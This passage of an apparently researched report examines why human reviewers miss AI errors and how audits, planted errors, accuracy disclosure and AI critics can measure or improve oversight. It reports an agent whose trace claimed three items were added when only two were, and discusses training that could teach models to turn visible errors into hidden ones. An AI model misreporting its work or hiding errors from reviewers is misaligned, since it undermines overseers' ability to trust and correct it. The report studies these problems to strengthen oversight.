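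The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors might find fewer growths. Three months is also a short time for the 19 doctors in the study to lose a skill, since each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

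The examinations done with AI give another reason to doubt that AI caused the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they used AI. AI usually raises detection in trials, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. However, the same pattern would appear if the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, and the difference between the two figures could be chance. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully without its prompts.

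Controlled experiments have found only small losses of skill, over much shorter periods. Manzey and colleagues had 56 students work with an aid and then without it. Students whose aid had carried out repairs had not improved at stabilising the system by hand, while the other groups had. But all groups had become better at diagnosing faults. Most students had kept checking the aid's diagnoses, which may have given them enough practice.

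Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Vaishya and Vaish worry that a trainee surgeon who always sees the AI's recommendation first could become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. Their editorial includes no measurements of this. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would not detect the problem, because these trainees would have had no earlier skill to lose.

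## What this means for oversight that relies on people

Organisations that use AI often rely on a person to catch its errors. That person may approve each action, review finished work, or rate outputs used to train the model. In all three cases, a reviewer who misses an error gives the same signal as one who correctly finds none.

### Approving each action

A coding agent can ask its user for permission before deleting a file, and a browsing agent can do the same before paying for tickets. Because the user answers before anything happens, a well-judged refusal prevents the harm completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of approval as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when people have many requests to review.

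Users can miss an error because they do not understand what a proposed action will do. They can also miss one because the agent leaves out a step, which nobody is then asked to approve. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use a browsing agent to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, an omission that no request for permission would have revealed.

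When a user approves a mistaken step, the agent continues and builds later steps on it. Meanwhile, the user learns that approving requests is usually fine. For example, if an agent asks for permission 500 times in a week and five of the requests are harmful, a user who approves everything without reading will be right 99% of the time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to keep approving actions stop paying attention to them. Reviewing each request properly is also hard, because the user has to judge the step, remember the agent's plan and past actions, and foresee the consequences. As we have seen, experienced Claude Code users often turn these approvals off.

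### Reviewing finished work

A person reviewing an AI's finished work can accept it, correct it or send it back. A hidden error looks like a plausible result, usually supported by evidence from the same AI. Once the reviewer accepts the result, other people start to use it, and the organisation counts it as a success.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking an AI agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, keeps a trace, a written record of its steps with screenshots. In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it.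 Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In another task, the trace listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it although only two were in the basket.

The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

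For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new interface with the old one. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old. But the reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the whole gain came from accepting two right answers that participants had rejected with the old interface.

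Participants who caught an error took less time with the new interface (230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before). However, those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). There were only 11 such cases with each interface, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. One possible explanation for the higher confidence is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

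Participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, so people at work may well catch fewer than 13 in 24 errors.

### A ledger of 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. They record 60 errors and miss 140, so the recorded error rate is 6%. If the reviewers then check half as much and catch only 15%, they record 30 errors and miss 170. The recorded error rate falls to 3%, even though the number of missed errors has risen by about a fifth.

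| | Wrong outputs | Recorded | Passed | Error rate on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 200 | 60 | 140 | 6% |
| **Reviewers check half as much** | 200 | 30 | 170 | 3% |
| **AI makes half as many errors** | 100 | 30 | 70 | 3% |

A manager who sees the recorded error rate fall from 6% to 3% cannot tell whether the reviewers have become less careful or the AI has improved. The true number of errors is the recorded number divided by the catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they record 60 errors and their catch rate is 30%, the AI made 200. A log of overrides, meaning cases in which a person rejected or changed the AI's output, contains the recorded number but not the catch rate, so 60 recorded errors could be all the errors the AI made or a small fraction of them.

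Approval counts have the same weakness. At the start, reviewers approved 940 outputs, of which 140 were wrong. A high override rate is also weak evidence of good oversight. A reviewer who rejected 100 outputs at random would have a higher rate than the careful reviewers in the ledger, but would typically stop only 20 errors while rejecting 80 good outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering rejection rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend, and a close reading of individual cases.

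Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for falling override rates, which may be a sign that reviewers have started to go along with the agent. But the rate would also fall if the agent improved. Review times are a little more useful, because someone who spends four seconds on a long report cannot have read it. Even a long review can miss an error, though, if the extra checks could not have revealed it, as often happened in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

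The ledger lacks a measured rate at which human reviewers catch errors. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for use, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Planted errors and audits are two ways to measure it.

### Training on people's ratings

When developers train a model on people's ratings, each approved output becomes an example of what the model should produce. In the ledger, 140 of the 940 approved outputs would be bad examples. A missed error in training can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas in the other two designs it affects the people who use that output.

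Missing errors at random does little damage to training. If reviewers approved a random 70% of wrong outputs and all the correct ones, training would still favour correct outputs. The danger is greater when reviewers consistently miss one kind of error.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are fairly easy to spot, and reviewers catch 60 of them. The other 100 are so well hidden that reviewers catch none. The overall catch rate is still 30%. Training might then teach the model to avoid the easy-to-spot errors, which would leave 100 errors, or to turn them into hidden ones, which would leave all 200. In both cases reviewers would find no errors and approve everything. Their ratings could no longer improve the model's accuracy because right and wrong outputs would score the same.

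The experiments on training that makes errors harder to see produced a milder version of the second outcome. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Tired reviewers approve outputs that read smoothly. Training on those approvals encourages confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to skim, so reviewers check even less. They call this loop "potential", and the research they cite supports separate links but not the whole loop.

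### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues say agents make this worse because they produce more material than anyone can read. Their users also have to get the task done while guarding against the agent doing it badly.

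People may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Better explanations and logs would help, but a tired user may not read them. Nobody has demonstrated that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, and training models on human approval rewards some of the habits that weaken oversight.

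The claim that oversight wears people down goes further than the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own boredom, and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither source measured how many of an agent's errors people missed. Studies of skill loss are also mixed, as the Polish colonoscopy data showed. Mitchell and colleagues' complaint about current tools has better support, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found people missing errors within a single session, too soon for skill loss to be the cause.

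### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

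Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They point out that it requires awareness of the bias but not a reduction in it, and they worry that providers will settle for a notice in the instructions. The simulation by Bahner and colleagues suggests that a notice might do little, since most of the students who had only been warned still overlooked the first fault that the diagnostic aid missed.

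The Act also divides responsibility awkwardly. Under Article 14, the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias appears in the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not mention automation bias, even though deployers decide how many cases each person reviews and how long they get. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could and should read the two articles together, so that deployers share the duty.

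Enforcement would be difficult even then. One bad decision rarely proves bias, so a regulator would need a series of them and would have to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That breaks the provider's rule, but the employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different test. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the timing of reviewers' decisions for signs of inattention.

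Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm each match made by systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. If each caught 30% of errors independently, together they would catch 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If they tended to miss the same errors, the second person would add much less. The rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

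None of these high-risk duties applies yet at the end of 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The delay gives regulators time to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) found no clear standard for this.

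### The case against requiring human oversight

Rules like Article 14 may do harm if the oversight they require does not work. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he found, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, frontline staff tend to get the blame, while the agency and the company that sold the algorithm escape it.

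In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants assessed defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would be able to review the case. Override rates would not be enough evidence, because an agency with the ledger's results could present its 60 corrections as proof of a working safeguard without mentioning the 140 errors that passed.

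Some evidence suggests that people can catch an algorithm's errors. Green himself notes that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by an algorithm that helped them screen reports of child abuse and neglect. They presumably did so because they could compare the algorithm's score with the caller's account.

Other researchers, including Sterz and colleagues in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), reply that the useful question is when oversight works. As *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises their answer, an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. When an error is hidden, the overseer lacks the relevant knowledge. A diligent reviewer with full authority to reject an output will still approve it if nothing they can see suggests that it is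 wrong.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces harm and dividing the work among several layers. A radiologist might correct one patient's report while a developer looks for patterns across thousands of reports and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Looking at many cases together can reveal a bias that no single case would show. But if the developer's data consist of the radiologists' corrections, errors that every radiologist misses won't appear in them.

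These replies concede much of Green's argument. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot really prevent. The remaining dispute is whether to require oversight and try to improve it, or to withhold permission to use a system until someone has shown that the oversight works. Green has the better case for systems whose errors are mostly hidden, because their records will look reassuring even if oversight is poor.

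Human review can still be useful. *READY or Not* cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the better of the two was sometimes the person, so the result does not show that adding a reviewer usually makes an AI's results worse.

### What people can still do

Even the reviewers in the ledger stop 60 errors per 1,000 outputs, which may well justify their wages. Reviewers do best when a failure is visible, as participants in the coding study did when code failed its checks.

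People can also stop a system without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. A few unexplained complaints may be reason enough. Stopping is therefore easier than correcting individual errors, but somebody still has to notice a warning sign and have another way to get the work done. The Royal Majesty's officers could have navigated by Loran-C instead, but they did not act on the warning signs.

Users also know things that they have not told the AI. In the aquarium task, the right answer depended on whether the family lived in Washington State and which days they would visit, because prices varied. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live there. One participant who received five of six recipes decided that five was enough. Users would still have to make such decisions with a more accurate model, though the model could prompt them to.

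People affected by a decision often know even more about their own case, so appeals can reveal hidden errors. But a low number of appeals is no better evidence that errors are rare than a low number of overrides. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may not know how to object, or may fear the consequences.

Finally, a person can take responsibility for a decision, which includes explaining it, correcting it and compensating anyone it has harmed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes Indian ration shops that used the national identity system, Aadhaar, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible when a shop denied someone food. Holding the shop assistant responsible would not have solved the problem unless the assistant also had the authority to hand over the food. Similarly, someone who reviews an AI's work can reasonably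 answer for errors they had the time and information to catch, but the people who set the workload and chose the system should answer for the rest.

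## Ways to make hidden errors visible

To oversee an AI well, people need to know how often it is wrong and, ideally, which outputs are wrong. Some remedies supply that information, while others only encourage people to make better use of what they already know, which helps if they know enough to recognise the error.

### Checking a random sample

An audit measures how often an AI is wrong. An auditor picks outputs at random and works out the right answer to each by a more reliable method than ordinary review, such as redoing a calculation or tracing every claim to its source. If 20 of 100 outputs turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% range of

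0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100)

or about 12% to 28%. That is imprecise but still useful. In the ledger of 1,000 outputs, the recorded error rate was 6%, so even this small audit would show that reviewers were probably missing at least half of the errors.

Checking 400 outputs would narrow the range to between 16% and 24%. The width of the range depends on how many outputs the auditor checks and very little on how many the AI has produced. An audit of 100 outputs is therefore about as informative for a system that produces 100,000 as for one that produces 1,000, and the larger system needs far less checking per output produced.

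An audit of approved outputs can also be used to estimate the catch rate. Reviewers in the ledger approved 940 outputs, of which 140 were wrong. An auditor who checked 100 of the 940 would typically find 15 errors, which implies about 140 in all 940. Reviewers caught another 60 errors, so the estimated total is 200 and the estimated catch rate is 30%. With only 100 checks, though, the true catch rate could be from about 22% to 44%.

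Small audits often miss rare errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors 37% of the time. An organisation worried about rare, disastrous mistakes can check more of its riskiest cases. It should report those results separately, because they do not represent the AI's work as a whole.

Auditors can miss errors too, especially if they only reread the output. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI that scores teaching videos and a test of it with 12 people who had teaching experience. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. An audit based on any of their impressions would have recorded the video as accurate.

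Most of the work in an audit is finding out what the right answer was in each case. If each check takes an hour, 100 checks take two or three working weeks. Sometimes the right answer can't be found unless someone goes against the AI's advice. For example, to learn how well rejected job applicants would have performed, an employer would have to hire some of them.

Reviewers learn from an audit only if they hear the results, so an organisation should show them which of their approved outputs the auditor found to be wrong.

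### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that someone puts into the material a reviewer checks, to measure the catch rate and give feedback. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. An organisation can use it to estimate the number of real errors without working out the right answer to every real output. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 30%. If they also catch 60 real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is 60 / 0.30 = 200.

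This estimate is also rough. With 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%, which puts the number of real errors between about 140 and 350. With 500 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 175 to 230, but reviewers would have to deal with ten times as many planted errors.

A larger sample will not help if the planted errors are easier or harder to spot than the real ones. In each row below, the AI has made 200 real errors.

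| Catch rate, planted errors | Catch rate, real errors | Planted errors caught (of 50) | Real errors caught (of 200) | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 15 | 60 | 200 |
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 60% | 15% | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 | 60 | 300 |

The third row is the most dangerous because reviewers still catch the planted errors but have become worse at catching real ones, so the AI appears to have improved. Planting errors that are too easy therefore gives false reassurance, and planting errors that are too hard makes the AI look worse than it is.

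Dong and colleagues tested people reviewing AI output by planting errors in it. The 12 participants scored 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching, from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Across the 26 planted errors analyzed, participants disagreed with the altered score 44% of the time. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right.

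Participants caught larger errors much more often. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. If an AI made 200 two-point errors and its owner planted only four-point ones, reviewers would catch about 58 of the real errors and 55% of the planted ones. The owner would then estimate the total number of real errors at 58 / 0.55, or about 105.

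The 44% figure may be too high for the AI's real mistakes. Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that people could not verify from the video alone, and those on which the experts had no clear consensus. That made the test fair to the participants, but real errors may not meet either condition. Catching the DNA mistake, for example, required knowledge of biology that at least one participant admitted lacking.

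Audits and planted errors can reveal different kinds of AI mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI that looks for mistakes in published research papers. People checked every problem it had reported in a random sample of 60 papers to find out how many were false alarms. This check could not reveal mistakes the AI had missed, so the researchers also put 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many it found.

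Planting errors takes more than the reviewers' time. Someone has to invent realistic mistakes and keep a record of them, so that the ones reviewers miss do not reach a customer or a patient. In the example with 50 planted errors, reviewers would miss 35.

### Fake weapons at the airport

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When screeners spot one, they learn at once that it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare. Managers can also use the results to decide who needs more training.

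Measuring an individual screener's performance is difficult. Someone who catches 80% of threats on average could easily score from 64% to 96% on a set of 25 images. The images also vary in difficulty, and some look unrealistic, because the software picks the object and its position at random. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results for each person and using a large library of images that represent the objects screeners need to find.

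Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets can also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls. In ordinary trials, a T appeared 10% of the time and students got no feedback. For some students, the researchers mixed 250 ordinary trials with 50 extra ones that always contained a T, and the program showed where it was after each extra trial. This raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. These students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

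In another experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. The researchers then tracked the eye movements of 32 people, who found 76% of ordinary targets when planted ones were mixed in and 68% when they were not. They looked sooner at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often, but they did not examine more of the display.

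The final experiment suggests that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, rather than from feedback alone. This fits Schwark and colleagues' finding that people caught more rare targets when they wrongly believed they had been missing them.

Errors planted in AI output to test reviewers should be of many kinds. A reviewer who keeps finding planted errors in dates may get better at checking dates but no better at noticing a missing warning. Similarly, Bahner and colleagues' students did not check diagnoses more carefully after experiencing missed alarms. Spotting a false claim also takes more knowledge than recognising a letter T, so a reviewer can look straight at a false claim and believe it. Planted errors can correct a reviewer's belief that errors are rare, but they cannot supply the knowledge needed to spot them.

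### Telling users how accurate the AI is

Once an organisation has measured an AI's accuracy, it can tell users how accurate the AI is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that one, two or three of the five were right. Half the groups learned this number before deciding whether to switch.

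| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy known | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The last two columns compare participants' final answers with their own first guesses. When the worst AI's accuracy was hidden, following its advice made participants significantly less accurate. When they knew its accuracy, this loss disappeared. Participants who didn't know their AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, so disclosure made little difference for the AI that was about that accurate.

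Disclosing the AI's record prevented the loss, but the informed group did not end up more accurate than the uninformed group. With the worst AI, final accuracy was 26% when its record was hidden and 25% when it was known, because the informed group happened to start with worse guesses. Participants also did not make full use of the information. Choosing at random among three contestants gives the right answer 33% of the time, so an AI that is right 20% of the time is worse than chance. Participants who knew this should never have switched to its answer, but they did in 14% of cases.

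These participants also had unusually good information, because the figure described exactly the five guesses in front of them. A developer's published accuracy usually comes from other people's questions and may not apply to a user's own. Knowing the correct figure changed behaviour in Lu and Yin's experiment, but in Kovach and colleagues' study, people judging ages from photographs used the AI's advice the same way whether or not they knew its accuracy.

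### Stating the risk of error

The wording of an accuracy figure may matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. The advice was correct for 50 and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

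| Experiment | Information before the task | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

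Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the risk of error rather than accuracy. In the first experiment, the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups favoured this advice but was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that stating the error rate helps compared with giving no information, although that difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

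The general warning had a significant effect in the second experiment but almost none in the third while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was switched off, participants in the third experiment still made some of its mistakes. Those who had read the warning misclassified 15% of the relevant samples, compared with 24% of those who had used the AI without reading the warning and 6% of those who had never received advice. The warning may have reduced the AI's lasting influence, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not significant.

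Participants could have found most of these errors by looking carefully, since people without AI advice got 96% of the same samples right. In the first experiment, the group with no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet still followed its bad advice the most. A warning can remind people to use knowledge they already have, but it is likely to do less for someone who could not recognise the error even after looking.

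### Asking people to be sceptical

Telling people to distrust advice can make them reject good advice as well as bad. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Some sorted geometric shapes by a hidden rule, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated ones. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

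Before the AI-assisted session, one group learned that the AI was generally good but could make mistakes. The other group was told the same and also advised to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The researchers measured performance with d′, a score for how well people tell two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. With the AI, d′ rose by 0.85 in the group advised to be cautious and 0.89 in the other. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, though one of the study's four experiments did show a benefit from the advice.

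The sceptical group gained less from correct advice than the other group did. It also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference was too small to distinguish from zero. TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, announced that calls for scepticism tend to worsen performance, but it is safer to conclude that this call did not help overall.

Participants noticed that the advice had got worse. Their trust fell and their distrust rose during the bad phase, although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. Performance also fell in both groups during this phase. People can therefore become warier of an AI without becoming much better at spotting its mistakes.

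Both groups knew that the AI could make mistakes, which may be why extra caution had so little effect. Participants also read the instruction only once, before they started. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. Paying people to be accurate had only a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, which also suggests that lack of effort is not the whole problem.

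### Making people answer first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with the advice did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

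Answering before seeing an AI's advice can make people resist good advice too. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

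The judge-adviser design already has people answer before they see the AI's advice, yet most participants in Jones and colleagues' second experiment still followed an assistant that had always been wrong. Answering first records what people thought before the AI influenced them, but it gives them no new facts, so it protects them mainly when they know enough to defend their answer.

Becker and colleagues review earlier research in which people who had to wait before reporting that they had found nothing still missed more targets when targets were rare. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help either. People evidently need some idea of what to look for, as well as time to look.

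If people record an answer before seeing the AI's advice, an organisation can also see which answers they changed afterwards, and an auditor can check whether those changes were improvements. But people have to do the work before they receive help, so the AI saves them less time.

### Showing where the AI is unsure

An AI could help reviewers by showing which outputs, or parts of an output, are most likely to be wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three such displays with 192 people who had no medical occupation. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right about four of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw shading on individual words, and a fourth saw none of these. Everyone could search the web or follow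 links before deciding.

None of the displays made people more accurate. Participants with no scores got about 66% of the questions right, and those with scores got between 62% and 65%. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step did not raise agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links and searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34% without scores. They seem to have used the scores instead of outside evidence.

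The quality of the scores matters more than their level of detail. The word scores came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. A model can give a word a low probability because a synonym would fit as well, yet give a high probability to a false claim. For the other displays, the researchers asked the model to rate its own uncertainty, and they note that models are often overconfident. They deliberately kept these flaws to reflect current methods.

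The experiment is therefore better evidence against showing inaccurate scores than against uncertainty displays in general. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful. A developer could use audited outputs to check whether answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Even accurate scores would mainly help users decide which answers to investigate, and users would still need a way to find the correct ones.

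### Practice at finding the AI's mistakes

Users might learn more from finding an AI's mistakes than from reading about them. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, tried this with 234 people who had to recognise fake hotel reviews. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews, did eight exercises and then judged ten more. In each exercise, most participants decided whether the AI was right, corrected its highlights and then received feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

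The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Participants who had done it switched to the AI's answer less often when they disagreed with it (28% of the time, down from 34%), and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews, so they would have done better by relying on it more.

He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it. The choice of exercises gave them good reason to be wary, because the AI was wrong in four of the eight, compared with two in ten during the main task. Anyone who treated the exercises as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was right only half the time. Training with selected failures can show people what errors look like, but it should also include the AI's true error rate.

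Changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group, so the study does not prove that the exercise caused the decline. Tiredness or some other effect of the long session may have contributed.

### Help from another AI

A second AI can point to a particular error, which many of these remedies cannot do. In Dong and colleagues' study, the AI spotted the DNA mistake that every human reviewer had missed. After participants saw the AI's comments, their scores also moved closer to the researchers' reference scores. Practice could explain some of this improvement, because no group scored the videos twice without the AI.

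In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false problems. A useful critique names a specific fault, which the reviewer can check with a test.

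In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges which is right. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories. The judges could not read the stories, but the debaters could quote from them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

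In a debate, the judge hears an opponent's reasons for doubting an answer, which a single persuasive adviser has no incentive to provide. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, one of the two debaters always defended the right answer. If an AI's answer is wrong and its opponent does not know the right one, the judge may still reach a wrong conclusion, even after a good debate.

Critics have the same weakness if they share the first system's errors. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 200 errors, as in the ledger, and a second AI flags half of the 140 they missed. If the reviewers correct everything it flags, they catch 130 errors in all. But if the second AI makes the same mistake as the first in 100 of those 140 cases and flags half of the other 40, the total is only 80. In the 100 shared cases, reviewers see the same wrong answer from two systems, which may be more convincing than seeing it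 from one.

One AI can catch errors that another misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, while all the systems together found 93. The remaining seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer with a list of what each paper should contain might catch more omissions.

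Combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. A tool that flagged every sentence would find nearly all the inserted mistakes but would be useless. The commercial tool that found the most errors missed by every other system was also expensive per error found.

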